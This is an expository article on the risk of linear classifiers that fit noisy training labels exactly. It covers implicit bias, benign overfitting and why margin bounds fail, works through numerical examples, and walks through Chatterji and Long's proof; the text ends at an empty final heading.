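# Risk Bounds for Interpolating Linear Classifiers in Logistic Regression and Support Vector Machines

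## Linear classifiers that fit every training label, and why older theory cannot judge them

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two groups with a flat boundary. Each input is a vector x of p numbers, and the classifier has a weight vector w of the same length. It predicts the label +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when negative. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are two standard methods for choosing w from n labelled examples.

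When p exceeds n, a linear classifier can reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones, and in some settings still predict new labels almost as well as any rule could. Statistics textbooks have long warned against fitting training examples perfectly, because real labels contain mistakes and a rule that reproduces them ought to predict badly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) quotes one book that dismisses a procedure merely because its output might pass through every data point. Theorems proved since about 2020 give conditions under which classifiers that fit every label predict well, with explicit bounds for finite n and p.

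### Risk, noise and separability

Suppose that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution over pairs (x, y), where y is the recorded label. The *zero-one risk* of w is the probability of an error on a fresh example:

R(w) = P( y (w·x) ≤ 0 ).

The *Bayes risk* is the lowest zero-one risk that any classifier, linear or not, can reach on that distribution, and the *excess risk* of w is R(w) minus the Bayes risk. The Bayes risk is rarely zero. For example, if *label noise* flips each true label independently with probability η < 1/2, even a classifier that always predicts the true label disagrees with the recorded label with probability η. Some theorems allow a harsher version, in which an adversary chooses which inputs to mislabel, with total probability at most η. Where the distinction matters, ỹ denotes the true label and y the recorded one.

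An *interpolating classifier* gives every training example its recorded label. A linear one exists exactly when the data are *linearly separable*, meaning some w satisfies y_i (w·x_i) > 0 for all i. The *margin* of w on example i is y_i (w·x_i)/‖w‖, the distance from x_i to the boundary, counted as negative if x_i lies on the wrong side. The margin of a classifier is its smallest margin over the training set.

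With at least as many dimensions as examples, separability comes almost for free. Stack the inputs as the rows of an n × p matrix X and the labels in a vector y. If the rows are linearly independent, as they are with probability one for Gaussian data with p ≥ n, the matrix XXᵀ has an inverse, and then:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y satisfies Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y,
so y_i (w·x_i) = y_i² = 1 > 0 for every i.

The argument works for any labels, even ones chosen by coin flips. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) reports a simulation with 100 examples, between 100 and 3,000 dimensions, and 5% of the labels flipped. The maximum-margin classifier had zero training error in every run.

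### Which solution training picks

If one w separates the data then infinitely many do, and they can differ wildly on new inputs. So the choice among them is what matters. Unregularised logistic regression minimises the average *logistic loss*

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−y_i (w·x_i))),

usually by *gradient descent*, which starts from w₀ = 0 and repeats w_{t+1} = w_t − α∇L(w_t) with a fixed step size α. On separable data this loss has no minimum. Take any separating vector u. The inner product u·∇L(w) is a sum of strictly negative terms at every finite w, so the gradient never vanishes and the descent never comes to rest. The loss falls towards zero while ‖w_t‖ grows without limit.

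The hard-margin SVM looks like a different method altogether. It solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1 for all i.

Rescaling w does not change its predictions, so we can fix the smallest value of y_i (w·x_i) at 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the shortest w that satisfies this constraint is the *maximum-margin classifier*, the separating hyperplane farthest from its nearest training point. The training points nearest to this hyperplane are the *support vectors*.

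Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the two methods end up with the same classifier. Let ŵ be the SVM solution. For any linearly separable data set, any starting point and any small enough step size,

w_t = ŵ log t + ρ_t, with ‖ρ_t‖ = O(log log t),

and therefore w_t/‖w_t‖ → ŵ/‖ŵ‖. For almost every data set the remainder ρ_t stays bounded. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, state the convergence of direction for any fixed step size. The tendency of a training algorithm to pick one particular solution, though nothing in the objective asks for it, is its *implicit bias*.

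This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. When w is long, example i contributes to the gradient with a weight of roughly exp(−‖w‖m_i), where m_i is its margin. At ‖w‖ = 100, an example with margin 0.5 has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of one with margin 0.6. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margin still move w, so w drifts towards a combination Σ a_i y_i x_i with a_i ≥ 0 and a_i nonzero only for those examples. This is the optimality condition of the SVM problem. The logarithm also follows from the exponential tail. If w_t = ŵ log t, the loss on a support vector is about exp(−log t) = 1/t, so each step has length proportional to 1/t, and the sum of these lengths grows like log t.

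Since R(w) depends only on the direction of w, a bound on the risk of the SVM is also a bound on the limiting risk of logistic regression (so long as test inputs have no chance of landing exactly on the limiting boundary). This is why the theorems in this area can cover both methods at once. There are some qualifications:

- The convergence is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t but the distance between directions only like 1/log t, so halving that distance takes the square of the number of steps. A run that stops early may give a noticeably different classifier.
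- The result belongs to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different implicit bias.
- The classifier has no intercept. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds one, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², which is not the usual SVM with a free intercept b.
- The equivalence concerns predicted labels only. Because ‖w_t‖ diverges, the logistic loss on noisy test data diverges too.

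The *minimum-norm interpolator* matters mainly because it has a formula. It is the shortest w with w·x_i = y_i for every i, and it equals the vector Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y from the separability argument. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to it. Its constraints are equalities, while the SVM's are inequalities, so the two solutions agree when every training example is a support vector. This happens in very high dimension, as *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) discusses.

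### How the theorems describe data

No useful guarantee for interpolating classifiers holds for all data, as will become clear below, so each theorem starts from a description of how the data arise. The most common is the *two-class mixture model*. A fair coin picks the true label ỹ, and the input is

x = ỹμ + z,

where the class means are ±μ and z is random scatter with mean zero and covariance Σ. Label noise then turns ỹ into y. The length ‖μ‖ is the *signal strength*. For Gaussian scatter with Σ = I the best rule is the sign of μ·x, which misses the true label with probability Φ(−‖μ‖), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Random flips at rate η raise the Bayes risk to η + (1 − 2η)Φ(−‖μ‖). With ‖μ‖ = 2 and η = 0.1 that comes to about 11.8%, nearly all of it due to the flips. The symmetry of the two means also explains why leaving out the intercept costs little here: the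 best boundary passes through the origin.

Most theorems let the scatter be *sub-Gaussian*, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, a random variable θ is sub-Gaussian if E[exp(θ²/K²)] ≤ 2 for some finite K, and the smallest such K is its sub-Gaussian norm. Bounded variables qualify, so yes/no attributes fit the theory as well as Gaussian ones do. The property is useful because weighted sums inherit it. Hoeffding's inequality, in its general form, gives for independent mean-zero θ_j with norms at most K

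P( |Σ a_j θ_j| ≥ s ) ≤ 2 exp(−c s²/(K²‖a‖²)),

with c an absolute constant. The score w·x is just such a weighted sum plus a shift, so the inequality converts facts about w into bounds on its risk.

The covariance Σ enters through its *effective rank*, a count of how many directions carry a comparable share of the variance. Two versions are in common use:

r(Σ) = tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ and R(Σ) = tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F²,

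where tr(Σ) is the total variance, ‖Σ‖ the largest eigenvalue and ‖Σ‖_F² the sum of the squared eigenvalues. (The letter R also denotes risk, but the argument always tells them apart.) Both equal p when Σ is the identity, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, show that r ≤ R ≤ r² always. They can be far apart. Take 10,000 directions of variance 1 and a single direction of variance 100. Then r is 101 while R is about 5,100, since one strong direction drags r down much more than R.

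If z and z′ are independent scatter vectors, z·z′ has mean zero and standard deviation ‖Σ‖_F, while ‖z‖² is close to tr(Σ) when the effective ranks are large. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is therefore typically about 1/√R(Σ), or 0.014 in the example just given. Later arguments use the fact that different training points are almost perpendicular when the effective rank is large, a property called *near-orthogonality*. Bartlett and colleagues also use r_k and R_k, which apply the same formulas after removing the k largest eigenvalues.

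### Why parameter counts and margins give empty bounds

Classical learning theory bounds the risk of a trained classifier without assuming much about the data. In the form that Belkin gives, with high probability every classifier in a family satisfies

risk − training error < O(√(cap/n)),

where cap measures the capacity of the family, for instance by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points to which the family can attach every possible pattern of labels. For linear classifiers through the origin the VC dimension is p. Once p ≥ n the right-hand side is of order 1 or more, and a probability is below 1 anyway.

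If the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the inputs, every classifier has risk 1/2. When p ≥ n, a linear classifier can still fit every training label, by the argument above. A bound that depends only on the training error, n and p and holds for every distribution must cover this case, so it cannot go below 1/2 for an interpolating classifier when p ≥ n, even with better constants.

Margin theory was the obvious way out, because it replaces p with a quantity that one can read off the training data. The sharpest version is recent: Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved an upper bound that matches a known lower bound up to constants. For inputs of length at most B and a classifier with margin γ on every training example, it reads

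R(w) ≤ c · ( ln(eΓ)/Γ + ln(e/δ)/n ), with Γ = γ²n/B²,

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided Γ ≥ 1. The dimension has disappeared. When Γ is large the guarantee is strong, and it needs no model of the data.

As an idealized case of near-orthogonal data, suppose the n training points are exactly orthogonal and each has length B. The minimum-norm interpolator is then w = Σ y_i x_i/B². Its squared length is n/B², so γ = B/√n and Γ = 1, and the bound is a constant however large n and p are. This margin does not depend on the labels. Coin-flip labels on the same points would give the same margin and a risk of 1/2, so the margin here cannot show whether the classifier has learned anything.

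Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, extended the point beyond exact orthogonality. The classical margin bound is roughly (‖w‖²/n)·tr(Σ). When every training example is a support vector, ‖w‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is at least n divided by the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. In the high-dimensional regime they study, that eigenvalue is at most 2 tr(Σ) with high probability, so the bound is at least 1/2. An older guarantee based on the number of support vectors divided by n is also uninformative, because that ratio is exactly 1. Refinements that use the whole distribution of margins do not help either, because all the margins are equal.

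Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues tested this numerically in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2021). They fixed n = 32, increased p, and trained hard-margin SVMs in settings where every example is nearly always a support vector. They compared the measured test error with the main term of a 2002 margin bound by Bartlett and Mendelson, 4‖w‖‖X‖_F/n. One experiment used independent standard Gaussian features and set the label by the sign of one of them, so the added features were irrelevant to the label. The other used "weak features", each equal to the same hidden number plus its own independent noise, and set the label by the sign of the hidden number, so each added feature was another noisy measurement of that number.

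| | Independent features | Weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Margin as p grows | rises | rises |
| Margin bound | always above 1, roughly flat | always above 1, roughly flat |
| Test error as p grows | rises | falls |

The bound stays flat because the inputs get longer at the same rate as the margin widens. For independent features, ‖w‖ is about √(n/p) and ‖X‖_F is about √(np), so the main term is about 4 at every p. I think the last row of the table is more damaging. A loose bound can still rank classifiers correctly, but here the margin improved in both experiments while the test error rose in one and fell in the other. These are small synthetic experiments with one bound, though the calculation with Γ suggests that the 2025 bound would do no better. Label noise does not explain the failure, since the training labels contained none. Muthukumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that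 some other notion of large margin matters, since maximising the margin is the same as minimising the norm.

Label noise is a separate difficulty that would remain even if margins were large. A margin bound is the training error plus a penalty. An interpolating classifier has zero training error, but its true risk is at least the Bayes risk, so the penalty must be at least the Bayes risk too. Belkin notes that such bounds can still be non-trivial for interpolating rules if the Bayes risk is small. Showing that the *excess* risk vanishes is much harder, because the penalty would have to converge to exactly the Bayes risk, and a formula with an unspecified constant in front will not do that. Margins may also shrink badly. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) proved that for smooth kernels (a way of running linear methods in a very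 high-dimensional space), the norm of a solution with zero training loss grows nearly exponentially with the amount of data.

Bartlett and Long showed in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) that any bound of a commonly proved type must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm interpolator in regression. They concluded that measures of complexity have to depend on the data distribution. A norm-based bound can avoid this failure. Koehler et al., in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), bounded the squared error of the minimum-norm interpolator by (σ + a complexity term)², up to factors close to 1, where σ² is the noise variance. When the complexity term vanishes, the bound reduces to σ², the unavoidable error. It can be this tight because it uses the covariance Σ.

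Bartlett and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name. *Benign overfitting* is fitting noisy training data perfectly while the test error approaches the Bayes risk. In linear regression they found that the cost of fitting the noise is, up to constants and a confidence factor, the noise variance times

k/n + n/R_k(Σ),

where k is the smallest number of leading directions whose removal leaves r_k(Σ) at least a constant multiple of n. The cost is small when few directions are strong and the rest are numerous compared with n, so that the noise spreads thinly over many directions that barely affect predictions. For classification the definition is the same with zero-one risk in place of squared error. "Approaches" then refers to a sequence of problems in which quantities such as n, p and ‖μ‖ grow at stated rates. Holding p fixed while n grows would not do, since noisy data eventually stop being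 separable and there is no interpolating classifier left to study.

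## A worked example: fitting wrong labels when data points are nearly perpendicular

The simplest classifier that overfits benignly is an average of the training examples. Take the two-class mixture model with Σ = I, flip each label at random with probability η, and let

w = (1/p) Σ y_i x_i,

where y_i is the recorded label. If the training points were exactly perpendicular and equally long, this w would point in the same direction as the minimum-norm interpolator. Gaussian points in high dimension come close to that: at p = 100,000 the cosine between two independent scatter vectors is typically about 0.003. The average should therefore behave much like the interpolating classifiers that training produces, and it has a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

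### The error of the plain average

Substitute x_i = ỹ_i μ + z_i, where ỹ_i is the true label:

p·w = (Σ y_i ỹ_i) μ + Σ y_i z_i.

The product y_i ỹ_i is +1 for a correctly labelled example and −1 for a flipped one, so the first sum is close to n(1 − 2η). The second sum is pure scatter. Since z_i is symmetric and independent of the label, y_i z_i is again a standard Gaussian vector, and the squared length of the sum is close to np. The inner product of μ with the scatter sum is comparatively small, and dropping it gives

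μ·w ≈ n(1 − 2η)‖μ‖²/p,
‖w‖² ≈ n/p + n²(1 − 2η)²‖μ‖²/p².

For a fresh point x = ỹμ + z, the quantity ỹ(w·x) is Gaussian with mean μ·w and standard deviation ‖w‖. The probability of missing the true label, or *clean error*, is therefore exactly Φ(−μ·w/‖w‖). (For sub-Gaussian scatter, Chatterji and Long replace this formula with the upper bound exp(−c(μ·w)²/‖w‖²).) To get the risk against recorded labels, use the identity that Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) state in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*:

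R(w) = η + (1 − 2η) × clean error.

Suppose n = 100, p = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 100 and η = 0.1, with exactly ten labels flipped. Then μ·w is 0.08, ‖w‖ is about 0.0326, and μ·w/‖w‖ is about 2.45. The clean error is about 0.7% and the error on noisy labels is about 10.6%. The Bayes risk is 10%, since Φ(−‖μ‖) = Φ(−10) is nearly zero.

The average also fits the training set. Call y(w·x) the *signed score* of an example, which is positive exactly when w reproduces the label y. For training example k,

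y_k(w·x_k) = ‖x_k‖²/p + (1/p) Σ_{i≠k} y_i y_k (x_i·x_k).

The first term is about 1. The second is about +0.08 if the label is correct and −0.08 if it is wrong, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Correctly labelled points therefore score about 1.08 and flipped points about 0.92. For w to misfit a flipped point's recorded label, the point's score would have to fall below zero, nearly thirty standard deviations below its typical value, so w fits all 100 recorded labels. Dividing the scores by ‖w‖ gives margins of about 33 for correctly labelled points and 28 for flipped ones.

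### Where the wrong labels go

A flipped training point scores 1 − 0.08. The −0.08 comes from the other 99 examples and on its own would give the point its true label. The 1 comes from the point's own term in the average, y_k x_k/p, and is large enough that the classifier fits the wrong label. On a fresh point, the same term contributes only y_k(x_k·x)/p, which is typically about 1/√p, or 0.003. The classifier therefore fits each wrong label along the direction of that point's scatter vector z_k, and a fresh point has almost no component in that direction. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant variables to slack variables, which a soft-margin SVM uses to absorb examples it cannot fit.

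Along the shared direction, each correctly labelled example adds ‖μ‖²/p = 0.001 to the signed score of a fresh point, which is a third of the random contribution from its own scatter. But the shared contributions add up in proportion to the number of examples, and the random ones only in proportion to its square root. With 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, the shared contributions total 0.08, against about 0.032 for the random ones.

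Flipping a label does not increase the scatter part, since y_i z_i has the same distribution whether y_i is right or wrong. The flips increase the error only because ten wrong labels cancel ten right ones, which reduces the net count from 100 to 80. With no flips, the ratio would be 3.0 and the clean error 0.13%. Ten wrong labels raise the clean error to 0.7%, and fitting them perfectly adds no further error, because w is computed as the same average whether or not it fits them.

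### A hundred times more dimensions

Near-orthogonality improves as p grows, so one might expect ever better results. Instead the classifier stops working. Dividing through by ‖μ‖ gives a cleaner form of the ratio:

μ·w/‖w‖ ≈ ‖μ‖ / √(1 + p/(n(1 − 2η)²‖μ‖²)).

When p is large, the ratio is roughly (1 − 2η)‖μ‖²√(n/p), which approaches zero as p grows if ‖μ‖ stays fixed. The table compares the first example with one at p = 10,000,000 and another at the same p with a stronger signal. All three have n = 100 and η = 0.1.

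| | p = 100,000, ‖μ‖² = 100 | p = 10,000,000, ‖μ‖² = 100 | p = 10,000,000, ‖μ‖² = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score, correct label | 1.08 | 1.0008 | 1.008 |
| Signed score, flipped label | 0.92 | 0.9992 | 0.992 |
| μ·w/‖w‖ | 2.45 | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Clean error | 0.7% | 40% | 0.6% |
| Error against noisy labels | 10.6% | 42% | 10.5% |

In the middle column, the classifier still fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions are little better than guessing because 100 examples are not enough to locate μ among ten million directions. Fitting the wrong labels is not the reason, since the clean error would be about 38% even if every label were correct.

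Nor would a cleverer method help much. Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2021), in *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model*, recall that with clean labels and Σ = I, the best worst-case error over all means of length at least Δ behaves like

exp( −Δ⁴ / (2(Δ² + p/n)) ),

up to a factor in the exponent that tends to 1. The exponent is half the square of the averaging ratio at η = 0, so the average already achieves it. For the error to vanish, ‖μ‖² must be much larger than √(p/n) + 1. That threshold is about 33 in the first column of the table and about 317 in the other two. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, likewise found that averaging within classes is asymptotically Bayes optimal for balanced classes whose means are Gaussian and equally strong. The plain average is a serious competitor here,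 even though it looks crude.

A flipped point keeps a positive score only while n(1 − 2η)‖μ‖²/p is below 1, so once ‖μ‖² exceeds about p/n, the average no longer fits the wrong labels and the SVM has to differ from it. When ‖μ‖² is between √(p/n) and p/n, the average both interpolates and predicts well.

The example assumes that the scatter has equal variance in every direction. Buna and colleagues studied covariances whose eigenvalues decay quickly, so a few directions carry most of the variance and training points are far from perpendicular. They proved that when the i-th eigenvalue decays like i^(−2a) with a > 1/2 and p is about n log n, every linear interpolator has excess risk of at least order 1/log n. Gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has excess risk of order n^(−2a/(2a+1)), but their stopping time depends on μ and Σ, which a practitioner would not know.

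### From the average to the support vector machine

The SVM is not exactly the average, and we can estimate the difference in the first example. Suppose the SVM solution is w = (1/p) Σ s_i y_i x_i, and ignore the small inner products between different scatter vectors. If every example lies on the margin, each signed score must equal 1. Write N for the net weight on μ, that is, 90 times the weight of a correct example minus 10 times the weight of a flipped one. The shared part of each score is then 0.001·N in size, and so

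correct: s = 1 − 0.001·N,
flipped: s = 1 + 0.001·N,

which gives N ≈ 73 and weights of about 0.93 and 1.07. Flipped points get some 16% more weight than correct ones, because they have to overcome the pull of μ. The ratio μ·w/‖w‖ drops from 2.45 to about 2.37 and the clean error rises from 0.7% to 0.9%. So exact interpolation costs about two tenths of a percentage point compared with the average. Minsker and colleagues point out that the average is also what least squares with a ridge penalty (a penalty on ‖w‖²) turns into as the penalty grows without limit. In this example, then, the most heavily regularised classifier and the unregularised one nearly coincide.

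Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) turned this resemblance into a theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the optimality conditions of a constrained problem. For the SVM they are the ones met earlier: w = Σ λ_i y_i x_i with every λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i positive only for support vectors. Let B_min and B_max be the lengths of the shortest and longest training inputs, and let ρ = B_max²/B_min². The data are *q-orthogonal* if

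B_min² ≥ q · ρ · n · max_{i≠j} |x_i·x_j|.

If q ≥ 3, then all the λ_i are strictly positive, and the largest is at most τ times the smallest, where

τ = ρ (1 + 2/(qρ − 2)).

As q grows and ρ approaches 1, τ tends to 1 and the SVM tends to the plain average.

The proof is short when all inputs have the same length B, so that ρ = 1. Let λ_j be the largest weight. It is positive, so example j lies on the margin and has signed score 1. Its own term contributes λ_j B², and the others can subtract at most n·λ_j·max|x_i·x_j| ≤ λ_j B²/q. Hence

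λ_j B² ≤ q/(q − 1).

Every other example k needs a signed score of at least 1, and the rest of the training set can supply at most λ_j B²/q ≤ 1/(q − 1) of it. Its own weight must make up the difference:

λ_k B² ≥ 1 − 1/(q − 1) = (q − 2)/(q − 1).

Dividing the two bounds gives τ = q/(q − 2). The labels enter only as signs, and the argument bounds every inner product by its absolute value, so it holds for any labels, including wrong ones. Chatterji and Long instead use the ratios between the examples' losses during training to get a comparable balance between examples.

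The theorem does not apply at p = 100,000 in the table, although the SVM does well there. The largest inner product among the 4,950 pairs of training points is around 1,250, and n times this exceeds the squared length of the inputs, so q is only about 0.8. At p = 10,000,000, q is about 8 and τ about 1.33 for both the weak and the strong signal. The theorem correctly describes the weak-signal classifier, which still errs 40% of the time, because near-uniform weights concern the form of the solution and good predictions also need enough signal.

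The condition is strict because it allows for the worst case, in which all n inner products are as large as possible and have the same sign. Random inner products mostly cancel. At p = 100,000, their sum for one training point is typically about 3,000, compared with 125,000 in the worst case. Allowing for the worst case forces p to grow like n² log n in the Gaussian case. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) instead measures near-orthogonality by subtracting the identity from the matrix of cosines between scatter vectors and taking the spectral norm of the result. This norm accounts for the cancellation and is only about 0.06 in the first example. The paper also shows that the inputs need not have roughly equal lengths.

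### The distributions that Frei and colleagues cover

Frei and colleagues then proved risk bounds for nearly uniform averages under two kinds of data. One has k clusters with nearly perpendicular means μ_1, …, μ_k. Each cluster has its own label, which flips with probability η, and the scatter has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. Their main requirements, up to constants and with logarithms left out, are

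- n ≥ k²,
- p ≥ n² and p ≥ n·max‖μ_q‖²,
- min‖μ_q‖ ≥ k.

For any η up to 0.49, the SVM then fits every label with high probability, and

R(w) ≤ η + exp( −n·min‖μ_q‖⁴/(C k² p) ).

With k fixed and p large, the exponent n‖μ‖⁴/p is the square of the averaging ratio, up to constants. The constant C is unspecified, so the bound gives the right scaling but cannot be used to calculate the 0.7% above. If each flipped example has at most τ times the weight of a correct one, the correct examples still outweigh the flipped ones within a cluster as long as 1 − η > τη, which gives the noise limit η < 1/(1 + τ). For τ = 1.33 this allows up to 43% wrong labels, and as τ approaches 1 the limit approaches one half.

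The theorem requires the cluster means to be nearly perpendicular. The mixture model in the worked example has two clusters at ±μ, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. Frei and colleagues say that a small modification of the proof does.

The other distribution has a single cloud centred at the origin, with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates after rescaling. The sign of the first coordinate determines the true label, and that coordinate has variance λ₁, larger than the rest. The excess over η is at most of order

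√(tr(Σ_rest²))/λ₁,

up to a logarithmic factor, where Σ_rest is the covariance of the remaining coordinates. The proof also needs √R(Σ) to be at least of order n log n, which is near-orthogonality again. The two demands pull against each other, because a larger λ₁ makes the label easier to read but also lines the points up along one axis. They are compatible if, for instance, λ₁ = p^(3/4) and the other variances are 1. Then p must be at least about n⁴ and the excess is about p^(−1/4), again without logarithms and constants. For n = 100 that means a hundred million dimensions for an excess of about 1%.

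The argument extends to neural networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which compute max(γt, t) for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. If q ≥ 3/γ³, every KKT point of the network's margin problem has a linear decision boundary, again defined by a nearly uniform average. The conclusion seems to hold even when q is much smaller. Frei and colleagues trained such a network on 100 examples in 800 dimensions with 15% of the labels flipped, where q is far below 1. It reached 100% training accuracy and the optimal 85% on fresh data. With 8,000 examples, also in 800 dimensions, its accuracy on fresh data was below the optimum by the time it had fitted every label.

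## Chatterji and Long's bound for two classes with some wrong labels

Frei and colleagues' risk bounds cover labels that flip at random. Two years earlier, Chatterji and Long proved a bound for the mixture model with means ±μ in which an adversary may choose which inputs get the wrong label. Classification has no simple formula for the solution, as regression does, so they follow gradient descent step by step and show that no training example ever gains much more influence than another.

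### The data and the assumptions

The data follow the two-class mixture model x = ỹμ + z, with scatter z = Uq. U is any rotation, and q has p independent coordinates, each with mean zero and sub-Gaussian norm at most 1. The coordinates may have different distributions, but E‖q‖² ≥ κp for some constant κ between 0 and 1. The adversary may make the recorded label y differ from the true label ỹ with total probability at most η.

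The limit on the sub-Gaussian norm fixes the scale of the data, which loses no generality because rescaling all inputs leaves the SVM's predictions unchanged. It also caps the variance of every coordinate of q at 1, while κ bounds the average variance from below. The effective rank R(Σ) is therefore at least κ²p, so no small group of directions can account for most of the variance. Gaussian scatter qualifies, up to rescaling, when all eigenvalues of Σ lie between κ and 1.

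The adversary changes the distribution, not the sample, so it must fix its rule for mislabeling inputs before the training set is drawn. For instance, it may mislabel every input in one region.

The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, for a large enough constant C that depends on κ, under these assumptions:

- (A.1) δ < 1/C
- (A.2) n ≥ C log(1/δ)
- (A.3) p ≥ C max( ‖μ‖²n, n² log(n/δ) )
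- (A.4) ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ)

The noise rate must also satisfy η ≤ 1/C. Assumption (A.2) keeps the share of wrong labels in the sample close to η, (A.3) makes the training points nearly perpendicular, and (A.4) puts every training input well on the side of the ideal boundary that matches its true label.

### The theorem

Under these assumptions the training data are linearly separable, and the SVM solution w satisfies

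R(w) ≤ η + exp( −c‖μ‖⁴/p )

for a constant c > 0 that depends only on κ. By the equivalence of Soudry and colleagues, the same bound holds for the limit of unregularised logistic regression.

The second term is small when ‖μ‖² is well above √p, and (A.3) caps ‖μ‖² at p/(Cn). Both can hold when p is much larger than n². For example, if n is fixed and ‖μ‖ = p^β with 1/4 < β < 1/2, the error tends to η as p grows, so a constant number of examples is enough. Because n doesn't appear in the exponent, extra examples make the assumptions harder to satisfy and never improve the bound. This is odd, since the plain average in the worked example gets better with more data.

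If labels flip at random, the Bayes risk is at least η, and the theorem bounds the excess risk by the exponential term. If the Bayes risk allows nonlinear rules, it can be below η even when the adversary uses its whole budget, although Chatterji and Long say informally that it is at least η in that case. For example, if the adversary mislabels every input in one fixed region, a rule that reverses its predictions there has the same error as it would without the mislabeling. The theorem then shows that the SVM's error is close to η, but not that it is close to the best possible.

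### The proof, step by step

*Error and alignment.* A prediction can differ from the recorded label only if the recorded label is wrong, which has probability at most η, or if the prediction differs from the true label. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of the second event by exp(−c(μ·w)²/‖w‖²), as in the worked example. The remaining step is to show that μ·w/‖w‖ is at least a constant times ‖μ‖²/√p.

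*Concentration.* Write u_k = y_k x_k for a training input multiplied by its recorded label. With probability at least 1 − δ there is a constant c₁ ≥ 1 such that

p/c₁ ≤ ‖u_k‖² ≤ c₁p for every k,
|u_i·u_j| ≤ c₁M for i ≠ j, with M = ‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ)).

In addition, μ·u_k lies between ½‖μ‖² and (3/2)‖μ‖² if label k is right, and between −(3/2)‖μ‖² and −½‖μ‖² if it is wrong. All these bounds hold for every example at once, and changing a label only reverses the sign of u_k, so they hold whichever labels the adversary changes.

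*Balanced losses.* Chatterji and Long work with the exponential loss, which leads gradient descent to the same direction as the logistic loss. Let ℓ_k = exp(−w_t·u_k) be the loss of example k at step t. Then

w_{t+1} = w_t + α Σ ℓ_k u_k,

so the loss of an example is also its weight in the next update. The danger is that a few mislabelled examples, being hard to fit, keep large losses and end up steering w.

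This danger would disappear if the u_k were exactly perpendicular, because each step would then multiply ℓ_k by exp(−α‖u_k‖²ℓ_k), regardless of the other examples. A large loss would therefore shrink faster than a small one. With small steps, ℓ_k would fall like 1/(1 + α‖u_k‖²t), and the ratio of two losses would approach the inverse ratio of their examples' squared lengths, which is at most c₁².

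For nearly perpendicular data, let A = ℓ_1/ℓ_2 be the ratio for any pair. One step multiplies A by at most

exp( −(αpℓ_2/c₁)(A − c₁²) ) · exp( 2αc₁M Σ ℓ_j ).

The first factor is the self-correction just described, and the second is the interference from other examples. Chatterji and Long show by induction that A never exceeds 4c₁². It starts at 1, because w₀ = 0 gives every example the same loss. As long as A is at most 2c₁², a small enough step can raise it by a factor of at most e^(1/8), which leaves it below 4c₁². Once A is above 2c₁², the first factor is at most exp(−αc₁pℓ_2). By the induction hypothesis no loss is above 4c₁²ℓ_2, so the second factor is at most exp(8αc₁³Mnℓ_2). The ratio therefore cannot rise if

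p ≥ 8c₁² n ( ‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ)) ).

Assumption (A.3) takes its form from this inequality. The first term in the bracket requires p ≥ C‖μ‖²n, and the second requires √p ≥ C′n√log(n/δ), which gives the n² requirement when both sides are squared.

*Few wrong labels cannot win.* Let S be the total loss at some step and S_wrong the part that belongs to mislabelled examples. The step increases μ·w_t by at least

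α‖μ‖² ( ½S − 2S_wrong ).

Since all losses are within a factor 4c₁² of each other, S_wrong is at most 4c₁² times the fraction of wrong labels times S. If that comes to at most S/8, the increase is at least α‖μ‖²S/4. (The printed proof uses S/4 in place of S/8, which would leave an increase of zero. The slip is harmless, because η ≤ 1/C and C may be as large as necessary.) Adding up the steps gives

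μ·w_t ≥ (α‖μ‖²/4) ΣS and ‖w_t‖ ≤ α Σ_steps Σ_k ℓ_k‖u_k‖ ≤ αc₁√p ΣS,

where ΣS is the total loss summed over all steps so far. After dividing, α and ΣS cancel, and letting t go to infinity yields μ·w/‖w‖ ≥ ‖μ‖²/(4c₁√p). This completes the proof.

### Where the number of examples drops out

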